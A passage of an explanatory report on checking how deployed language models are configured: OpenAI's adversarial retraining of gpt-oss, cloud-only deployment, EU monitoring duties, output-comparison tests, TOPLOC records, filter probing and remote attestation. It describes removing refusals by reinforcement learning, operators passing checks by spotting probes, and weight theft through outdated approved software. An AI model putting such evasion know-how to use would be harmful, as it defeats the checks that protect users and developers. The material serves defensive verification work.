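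Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried this before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and retrained gpt-oss, working mostly on the larger of its two models, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task repeatedly, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely.

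The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its performance on general benchmarks held up. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

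In the biology tests, looking only at the released version would have been misleading. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

OpenAI compared the retrained model with a version of o3 that would answer harmful questions. The company had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, at which a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

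The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 did better on every test. In simulated networks that required a series of steps, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The retrained model could look things up online but did not try to in 74% of cases.

Retries matter more when an attacker runs the model on their own machine, because the developer can't count them or cut off the account. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws might find this practical, but that so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

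OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also argued that the release added little risk, because another model with published weights already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The researchers had not retrained the rival models it was compared with, so the comparison probably underestimated their capabilities. That strengthens OpenAI's argument, but it also suggests that published weights as a whole pose a greater risk.

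There are good reasons to doubt that the study found the true maximum. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, and others have obtained better results with systems that divide work among several agents. They also did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's original training data. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI now treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. That fits awkwardly with using a single round as an upper bound, especially for weights that stay in circulation while attackers' methods improve.

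Comparing each release with existing models can also let risk build up. Each release looks harmless if it is only slightly more capable than the last published model, but the series can still end at a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. They expect that even small open models could eventually reach High, at which point the test would give a developer a reason not to publish. New methods might make weights harder to retrain for harm, but the researchers mention these as future work.

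Worst-case testing also doesn't suit every kind of harm. It can work for biological weapons because a model that lacks the knowledge can't supply it under any system prompt. But any capable model can recommend a fund if told to, so under the worst configuration it would break the bank's rule almost every time. The developer still needs A2 for that rule.

### Keeping the weights in the cloud

OpenAI chose to keep control of the deployment in its February 2026 agreement with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department can use the models only through the cloud, not on edge devices (computers at the place of use, such as one inside a drone). OpenAI runs the safeguards and can update its classifiers, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help the department and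 stay "in the loop". Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* also reports the restriction to cloud networks and the plan to send engineers.

OpenAI presents this arrangement as a way to verify three limits for itself: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. On weapons, the restriction to the cloud goes further than the published contract wording, which prohibits using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That wording would leave room for such use where human control isn't required. OpenAI answers that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the agreement doesn't provide. This seems right for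 a drone that has to work without a signal, but less certain for a weapon with a reliable network connection.

Surveillance is harder to detect, even with full access to the requests. An analyst might give the model a list of phone records and ask which people met each other. Whether this is lawful could depend on whose records they are and how the department obtained them, and the request may not include either fact. OpenAI's classifiers could flag the request, and its cleared staff could ask about it, but the staff would rely partly on the department's answers.

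Cloud deployment also doesn't guarantee that the developer sees the traffic, as Bedrock shows. OpenAI states that it runs the safeguards, but it doesn't say in the announcement which company operates the machines, how long anyone keeps the records, or what its staff may read. An outsider therefore can't tell from the announcement how well OpenAI could check A1 to A5 in this deployment.

Cloud access makes the contract easier to enforce. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, and ending access would stop further use of the models. If the department held an unlocked copy of the weights, it could keep using them after the contract ended. But the restriction covers only the models OpenAI supplies under the agreement, and anyone can already download gpt-oss and run it on a device OpenAI can't observe.

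### What the EU Code asks developers to monitor

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must explain to the EU's AI Office how it complies by other means, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. The rules for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

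Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already excluded models with systemic risk from its exception for open-source models. The final text, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "appropriate" monitoring once a model is on the market. A developer that builds its own products on the model must monitor it in those products, but has no similar explicit duty to monitor it in another company's product.

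The Code gives eleven examples of monitoring methods, and most of them work without access to anyone's traffic. A developer can collect feedback from users, pay people who report flaws, talk to affected groups, and search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. It can also log inputs and outputs in a way that protects privacy, but for a model on the bank's servers it needs the bank's cooperation. The developer must take the examples into account but does not have to use them all.

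Several other duties depend on what the developer knows. It must keep a description of how the model fits into other systems "insofar as the Signatory is aware", and report serious incidents to the best of its knowledge. It must also update its safety report within a reasonable time after learning that the model's use has changed enough to undermine its argument that the risk is acceptable. If thousands of companies removed a safeguard from their private copies and the developer never heard about it, the developer would not have to write a new report.

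This could reward a developer for not looking. The Code partly counters that incentive by requiring developers to consider the monitoring methods, search police and media reports for serious incidents, and tell the companies that build on their models how to report them. A developer must also state its assumptions about how others will use the model and integrate it into their systems, and the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. For the bank's assistant, that would mean writing down something like A1 to A5. But the Code is aimed at large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it would hardly apply to poor investment advice.

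The Code is stricter about testing before release. Developers must try to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and the Code suggests fine-tuning as one way to do this. They must also choose safeguards that suit how they release the model and can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning to remove them. For published weights, these requirements favour a study like OpenAI's, because refusals offer little protection if an attacker can train them away.

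The Code requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. Publishing the weights makes this duty easier to meet, because a public download counts as access. Researchers can then study the model without the developer watching or limiting their tests.

If the developer later decides that the risk is unacceptable, it must act, and the Code's options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The developer can stop serving the model through its own API that day. If it has published the weights, it can take down the download page, but the bank's copy will keep running.

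## Can outsiders work out the configuration by testing the outputs?

Outsiders can work out parts of the configuration. A tester with a copy of the weights can often discover, for less than a dollar, that a hosting company is running a different model or a version with heavily rounded weights. Detecting small changes in precision or temperature takes thousands of tokens and usually some help from the operator. Testing can't rule out that a filter is sometimes off, and all of these methods work badly if the operator can recognise the test requests.

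### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose Meta suspects that a hosting company has rounded the weights in its copy of Llama. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a two-sample test for this. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the hosting company and to a reference copy of the weights, then compares the two collections of answers. The tester needs many answers because the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. If the answers differ more between the two sources than within each source, the two are probably not running the same model in the same way.

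To measure how similar two answers are, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which they have the same token or character. Let $s_{PP}$ be the average similarity between two reference answers, $s_{QQ}$ the average between two of the hosting company's answers, and $s_{PQ}$ the average between one of each. The test uses

$$D = s_{PP} + s_{QQ} - 2s_{PQ}$$

which is zero on average if the two sources behave identically. Take the bank's one-word answers, with the reference copy at a temperature of 0.5 and the hosting company at 1. Two reference answers match 76.6% of the time, two of the company's match 51.0% of the time, and one of each matches 60.7% of the time, so $D$ is about 0.06.

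Chance can produce a positive $D$ in a small sample. To allow for this, the tester can pool the answers, repeatedly shuffle them into two new groups and recalculate $D$ each time. If the original $D$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the sources differ, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median power against rounded and watermarked models was 77.4%, so a typical test would miss about one altered model in four. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It had a better than even chance of detecting further training after only 42 steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is useful for A1, because a tester might notice that the bank had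 retrained a model without knowing what the bank had trained it to do.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Perplexity and Amazon Bedrock had the most failures, and Perplexity's services failed every test. One Perplexity service's answers differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

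A failed test doesn't reveal the cause, because rounding, a watermark, an extra system prompt or a wrong temperature could all produce the same result. For a safety argument, any of these would be a reason to investigate, but the developer would still have to find out which assumption had failed.

Later researchers have tried to learn more from fewer requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) summarises one such method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test. The tester asks the hosting company each question once, generates about 100 answers with a local copy of the model, and uses the local model's probabilities to rank the company's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Asking each question only once should make the test harder to spot, but the test can't reliably tell an 8-bit model from the original. This may matter little for refusals, which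 8-bit rounding has barely changed in experiments.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. Since OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's weights, the reference answers came from the official model. On one service, the answers from both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini to mathematics and science questions differed significantly from those of the official models. The bank could compare Claude on Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's API in the same way. If the answers matched, the bank would know that the two services behaved alike, but not that either was running the version Anthropic had tested.

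### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies sell access to them. Moonshot's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* acknowledges that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across these vendors. To show customers the differences, Moonshot released a test that sends a fixed set of conversations to a vendor. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test compares the vendor's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity.

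vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how far behaviour can drift without any change to the weights. An engineer ran the published Kimi K2 weights on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls from about 4,000 requests, against 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The main fault was in how the software formatted the conversation. It left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the text instead of answering. Two smaller faults inserted stray text into some prompts and discarded tool calls with slightly unusual labels. After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

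The repaired system still sometimes called tools that were missing from the current request, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents this with its Enforcer component, which lets the model write calls only to tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. This affects A5, because if a bank ran the model on its own servers and left code execution off the tool list, the model might still try to call it, and the bank's software would have to reject the call.

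Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from incorrect sampling settings. The verifier therefore first checks that the vendor enforces the required settings, and runs the remaining checks only if the vendor passes. Those checks cover images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, Moonshot's own API scores 98.4, which gives vendors a figure to match. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. The Kimi team plans to keep a public table of vendors' results.

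The problem also affects models other than Kimi. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found surprising differences in performance between companies serving gpt-oss-120b. Benchmarks like these are good at finding vendors' mistakes but less reliable at catching deliberate cheating, because a vendor can look up public test questions and serve the correct model only for those.

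### Testing for a known system prompt

A two-sample test can also help with A2. In 2025, Levin and colleagues proposed prompt membership inference, a method that tests whether a known prompt is in use. The developer knows which system prompt it tested for the bank, so it could put the same questions to the bank's assistant and to its own copy of the model with that prompt, then compare the answers.

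The result depends on which questions the tester asks. If the bank deleted only the ban on investment recommendations, answers about card fees might not change, so the tester would have to ask about funds. It might be simpler to check that restriction by asking the assistant a hundred times whether to buy a particular fund. Comparing answers is more useful for changes the tester hasn't anticipated, but it would also detect harmless ones, such as a new greeting.

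A tester can look for traces of the prompt inside the model's computation with the operator's help. A model processing text computes intermediate numbers called activations, which depend on the weights and on the whole context, including the system prompt. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator save the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer once every 32 new tokens and pack each set into a 258-byte record. The tester later runs the entire conversation through their own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the saved ones. This takes a single pass, because the tester already has the answer and doesn't need to generate it token by token.

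Slight differences in rounding between machines affect small activations more than large ones, so TOPLOC keeps only the largest. The verifier rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) or if the remaining digits are too far off. Correct runs on different chips and software never had more than 28 wrong exponents.

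Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with three hidden instructions: advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid discussing homelessness and poverty, and praise tacos. Every altered run had at least 67 wrong exponents, so the verifier would have rejected them all. TOPLOC also distinguished four different models without error, and always caught 16-bit computation that an operator passed off as 32-bit. Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and light retraining to be much harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was also small, and they did not test compression of the KV cache.

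A developer could in principle use TOPLOC to check A2 without reading the bank's prompt. It would ask the assistant a question through the bank's app, collect the answer and its records, and repeat the computation with the tested prompt. A mismatch would mean the prompt or another part of the configuration was different. But the operator would have to produce the records, and the bank would have to pass them on. The developer would also need to know any customer name or date that the bank inserts into the prompt.

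### Checking how the model chose each token

TOPLOC can't establish A3, because its records show that the correct model processed the answer, but not that it generated it. An operator could generate the answer with a cheaper model and use the correct model only to compute the activations for the finished text, and the records would still pass.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap with a random seed that the operator shares with the verifier. Common serving software, including vLLM, chooses a token by adding a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score $z_i$ and taking the highest total:

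$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

Over many draws, this gives the same probabilities as the softmax formula. Anyone who knows the seed can recompute the random numbers and work out which token should have won. Suppose a seed gives these numbers for the bank's question about the fund:

| First token | Score | Random number | Total at T = 0.5 | Total at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
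| Perhaps | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Yes | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

At the tested temperature of 0.5, the answer has to begin with "No". If the verifier didn't know the seed, a "Yes" would prove little, because the bank should expect about 16 in a thousand conversations. With the seed, the verifier can see that "Yes" fell 0.75 short of the winning total, so something else, perhaps a higher temperature, must explain the answer.

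Slight rounding differences can still change which of two very close totals is higher. In the experiments, correct runs agreed with the verifier on more than 98% of tokens. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence, so the verifier averages the shortfalls over many tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty configuration scores worse than a batch from a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

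| Fault | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache at 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

The small change in temperature was hard to detect because the correct runs came from several types of machine, and the variation between them hid it. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change reliably. In the bank's case, the developer would therefore want to match AWS's hardware and software before drawing conclusions about small changes in temperature.

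Knowing the seed also makes cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues simulated an operator that ran a model at 4 bits and adjusted the temperature until its answers looked as probable, on average, as those of the original. A simple check of the answers' probabilities then did little better than chance, while a check that used the seed still worked.

In another experiment, the software picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time, a fault loosely similar to the one Anthropic had in 2025. The averaged score did not detect this fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the largest shortfalls detected it within 10,000 tokens. A developer could run this check on its own service to find faults before users do.

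The check is cheap because running a model costs a few dollars per million tokens and the verifier needs only a small random sample. Cryptographic proofs that the operator did the computation correctly would be stronger evidence, but they are far too slow. One system, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

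The main obstacle is access, because the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the exact sampling method. Only Anthropic could check Claude on Bedrock, and it would need AWS to cooperate on the seeds. At a temperature of zero, the verifier doesn't need the seed, because the model should always choose the most likely token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest operator could pass this kind of check by running the correct model only when a request sets the temperature to zero.

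### Looking for a missing filter

A4 covers every answer, so a tester has to estimate how often the filter is off. Suppose it is off for 1% of requests, at random. Suppose also that the tester has a question that always makes the model reveal another customer's account number, so that a missing filter is certain to show. With 300 independent probes, the chance of catching at least one unfiltered answer is

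$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

If all 300 answers come back filtered, the tester can be fairly confident that the filter is off for less than 1% of requests. If it were off for 0.1% of requests, 300 probes would miss this about three times in four, and the tester would need roughly 3,000 to have a 95% chance of catching it. Real probes are less dependable. If the model revealed the number only half the time even with the filter off, the chance of catching a filter that was off for 1% of requests would fall from 95% to 78%.

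The calculation also holds only if the failures are random. If the filter crashed every night between two and three, a tester who sent all 300 probes at noon would find nothing. Probes sent through the website would also miss a filter that was absent only from the Android app. Spreading the probes across times, devices and account types would help, provided that the tester included those where the filter failed.

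If the bank can recognise the probes and treat them differently, the 95% figure no longer holds. The bank could switch the filter on for every probe and off for everyone else, and all 300 probes would pass. If it recognised only 270 of them, the other 30 would reveal the missing filter just 26% of the time, and the tester wouldn't know that any had been recognised. Probes can be easy to recognise because they may repeat the same questions, come from a new account or use an unusual temperature.

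One defence is to choose which requests to check after the operator has answered them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system that trained a model on computers its developers didn't control. Each computer had to submit TOPLOC records for all its work, and the checkers could then verify a random sample. The people running the computers couldn't predict which answers the checkers would pick, so they had a reason to do all the work properly. To copy this, the developer would need real conversations from the bank's customers, and the bank may have chosen Bedrock or zero data retention to protect those conversations. TOPLOC records also wouldn't show whether the bank's filter had run, because it runs after the model has written its answer. Remote attestation is meant to avoid the sampling problem by having the hardware report which software it loaded.

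### What a pass covers

*Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a passed test as proof that a hosting company is serving the model faithfully, because the test compares answers only on the prompts in the sample. A hosted model could pass a test on 25 Wikipedia passages and still refuse questions about weapons less often than the original. The hosting company could also change its software the day after the test. A developer that wanted to cite such tests in a safety case would have to repeat them regularly and include questions about the behaviour it cared about.

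Testing also requires access to the tool. The developer can't sign up as a customer to reach a tool that only the bank's staff use, and may not know the tool exists. The bank could give the developer a test account, but then the bank would know exactly which requests were tests.

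## How does remote attestation work, and what does it prove?

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement of which software a machine loaded, and a remote party checks the statement before sending the machine anything secret. A valid attestation shows that genuine hardware started particular software. Apple and Google have built AI services that use attestation to show users what software handles their requests. The developer whose model the bank runs needs proof about the bank's machines instead. Attestation can help with A1 if the developer licenses its weights in encrypted form.

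### The parties to an attestation

Suppose the bank rents a cloud server with an Intel processor and eight GPUs, the chips that do most of a language model's arithmetic. The developer supplies encrypted weights and will release the decryption key only to a server that runs serving software the developer has approved. *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a similar case in which the customer may be the attacker.

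The bank's server is called the *attester* because it produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* checks the evidence, and the *relying party*, here the developer's key server, acts on the result. Intel is the *endorser* because it certifies that the signing key belongs to one of its chips. The verifier also needs the expected hashes, called reference values, which the developer can calculate from the software it approved.

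The developer could verify the evidence itself or use a separate service. For example, the AI company Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority as the verifier for its Model Vault Encrypted service, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

The bank's server could send its evidence to the developer, which would forward it to the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model. In their passport model, the server gets a result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. The bank might prefer the passport model because it could show the same result to the developer and a regulator without giving either the underlying details of its systems.

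### One exchange, step by step

The measuring begins when the server starts. A small program that is fixed in the hardware hashes the next program before running it, that program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the serving software. If $x_k$ is the $k$-th program, the machine can combine the hashes like this:

$$m_k = H(m_{k-1}, H(x_k))$$

Each value depends on every program loaded so far. A malicious program can't remove itself from the record, because the machine measured it before it ran.

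When the server needs the weights, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server creates a new pair of keys inside its protected memory, one public and one private.
3. The processor signs the measurements, the nonce and the public key, using a signing key rooted in the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signed statement and sends its result to the developer's key server.
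5. The key server encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the server's public key, so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

Each check in step 4 prevents a different attack:

| What the verifier checks | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|
| The statement contains the nonce it just sent | The bank replays a statement from last month, when it ran the approved software |
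| The signature traces back to Intel's certificate | An ordinary machine imitates a protected one |
| The firmware is recent enough | The chip is genuine but has a known security flaw |
| Debug mode is off | Someone reads the protected memory with debugging tools |
| The hashes match the reference values | The server runs altered software that copies the weights |
| The public key is part of the signed statement | Another machine forwards a genuine statement and collects the decryption key |

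The developer has to keep its list of approved hashes up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that an attacker could run an old software version with a known flaw, pass the check and then exploit the flaw to steal the weights. If the developer keeps the key in a cloud company's key service, someone who takes over the developer's cloud account can also edit the rule for releasing the key so that any machine can get it.

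The paper also recommends that the protected program be a general loader that works with many models. The measurement is then the same whichever model the bank runs. The developer knows that its key unlocks only its own weights, but if the loader can also round weights to 4 bits as it loads them, the measurement is the same whether the model runs at the tested precision or an untested one. To establish A1, the approved software would have to reject other weights and formats.

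### From the processor to the GPUs

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share a server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. Earlier technology such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written programs, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP, called a confidential virtual machine, can run ordinary serving software.

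The weights and conversations also pass through the GPUs, so the processor's protection alone would not be enough. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can start in a confidential mode and produce their own attestation reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The processor and the GPUs encrypt the data that passes between them, and the GPUs also encrypt the data they send one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. The GPU releases the keys for these encrypted connections only after the attestation passes.

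Such a server is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from all the parts and sends it to the verifier. On the bank's server, the confidential virtual machine could add the reports of all eight GPUs to its own. If the verifier accepted reports from only seven GPUs and the eighth was running in ordinary mode, the eighth could expose its share of the weights and of the customers' conversations.

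Some accelerators have no confidential mode. Engineers can then let only the protected virtual machine access the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this is not fully secure, because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

### How much protection slows a model down

Measured slowdowns range from about 1% to almost 40%, depending heavily on the software. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek (2025) found that throughput, the amount of text the system handles per second, fell by 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 chip, with smaller losses as batches and inputs grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5% to 20.2% when one H100 served many requests at once.

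The newer B200 can lose less. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, and measured losses of about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. But a single B200 lost 35% to 39% in one mode of an unmodified version of SGLang, a serving program. A bank that needed 100 ordinary servers would need about 103 at a 3% loss and 125 at a 20% loss.

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from submitting instructions to the GPU. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test program that submitted about 181 instructions per step, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program bundled each step into a single submission, a step took 2.59 milliseconds with protection and 2.50 without.

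Long prompts with short answers also have a high overhead, because the GPUs have to exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt. This might affect the bank's assistant if it processes pages of account history to give a one-line reply.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in the technology. They did not measure how long attestation and startup take. They report that one early run showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%, because they had not restarted the machine first. Such differences in setup may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

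The protected mode can also change how the model computes its answers. It blocks one method that GPUs use to share data, so some software switches to a different routine, which might round numbers slightly differently. A developer that wants to rely on its measured failure rate should therefore test the model in this mode.

### Connecting a hash to readable code

A matching hash shows only that the server loaded the expected file, so somebody still has to know what the file does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties be able to read the source code of the program that handles the decrypted weights and conversations. But the processor measures the binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source. Whoever controls the compiler could add a function that leaks data, and nobody would find it by reading the source.

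A reproducible build addresses this problem because anyone who runs the build process on the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The developer could publish the hash of its serving software, and the bank could build the software again and compare the hashes. Every step has to be repeatable, including the packaging. If a tool wrote the current time into the file, the two companies would get different hashes from identical code. Without a reproducible build, specialists can use analysis software to compare the binary with the source, but this requires more judgment than comparing two hashes.

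The two companies would also get the same hash if both included the same malicious library. The file may contain a language interpreter, an operating system and many libraries that neither company wrote, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping outside components to a minimum.

A company that runs a public service could also show researchers a harmless version of its software and run a different version for one person it wanted to spy on, with a valid signature on each. A public log makes this harder. The company adds the hash of every version to a log from which it can't remove entries unnoticed, and each user's device refuses to send data to a server whose software hash isn't in the log. The company could still log a malicious version, but researchers would then have a chance to find it.

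### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, is the fullest public design of this kind. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the system, requires that servers keep no user data after answering, that staff can't bypass the protections even in an emergency, and that an attacker can't single out one user. Apple wants technology to enforce these rules and outsiders to be able to check them.

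When an iPhone uses PCC, it builds a request containing the prompt, the model name and the inference parameters. Apple's load balancer offers the phone a small group of servers. The phone checks that each server has a valid certificate and that the measurements of its software match a release in the public log. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's IP address from Apple. The load balancer has no access to the prompt or the sender's identity. An attacker who compromised one server therefore couldn't easily route a particular person's requests to it.

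Apple built the servers without remote login or general-purpose logging, and only predefined metrics can leave them. Restarting a server destroys the keys to its data storage. The same restrictions would make faults in serving models, like Anthropic's in 2025, even harder to diagnose.

Apple publishes the binaries of every production release, and researchers can run a version of the software on a Mac. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple also released a detailed security guide. But Apple promised source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers have to study much of the system as machine code. Apple can also wait up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, so a bad release could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could inspect it.

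Users still have to trust Apple. *PCC* (2024), an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple endorses the hardware, supplies the reference values and writes the software that checks them on the phone. If Apple certified a server that misreported what it was running, the phone couldn't detect this independently. Apple has an outside observer monitor its hardware checks, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

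In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX, Google's Titan security chips and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised now needs attestation from at least two independent vendors. This partly answers Trail of Bits' objection, because one dishonest chip maker should no longer be able to fake the whole result. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over that summer. InfoQ (2026) reports that the servers with Apple's own chips still run alongside the new ones.

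### Google's service and Anthropic's design

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, lets outsiders check less. A user's phone verifies a front-end server, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. The front-end server then connects to the other servers, including those that run Gemini on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google checks these servers against reference values that it keeps internally, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). The phone therefore has to rely on Google's front-end software to check the servers behind it.

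Google publishes the hashes of the service's application binaries in a ledger. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, objects that the code is closed and that no binary is available for inspection. With only a hash, an outsider could notice that Google had changed the software but could not find out what the software does. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a future release.

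For the first release, Google relied on an outside audit by the security company NCC Group. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, according to NCC Group (2025). They examined the architecture and the TPU platform but not the confidential computing platform built on AMD's technology. They found that an attacker could identify some users under certain conditions by studying the timing of traffic through the relay that hides users' addresses. Google considered the risk low because the traffic of many users obscures the pattern, according to The Hacker News (2025).

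In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) published a paper describing a design rather than a service. The design involves three parties who don't trust one another: the model owner, the data owner and the company that runs the machines. The data owner checks the server before sending a prompt, and the model owner checks it before releasing the key to the weights. The paper covers both cloud platforms and customers' own premises, so it applies to a deployment like the bank's.

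OpenPcc criticises the paper for giving only a high-level overview and no deployable implementation. The paper doesn't show that Anthropic runs Claude this way. It also warns that a flaw in any of the chips, the loader or the key server could defeat the protection.

### Who proves what to whom

Apple's and Google's services prove something to the user about machines that the user doesn't control. A developer checking the bank needs the proof to run in a different direction:

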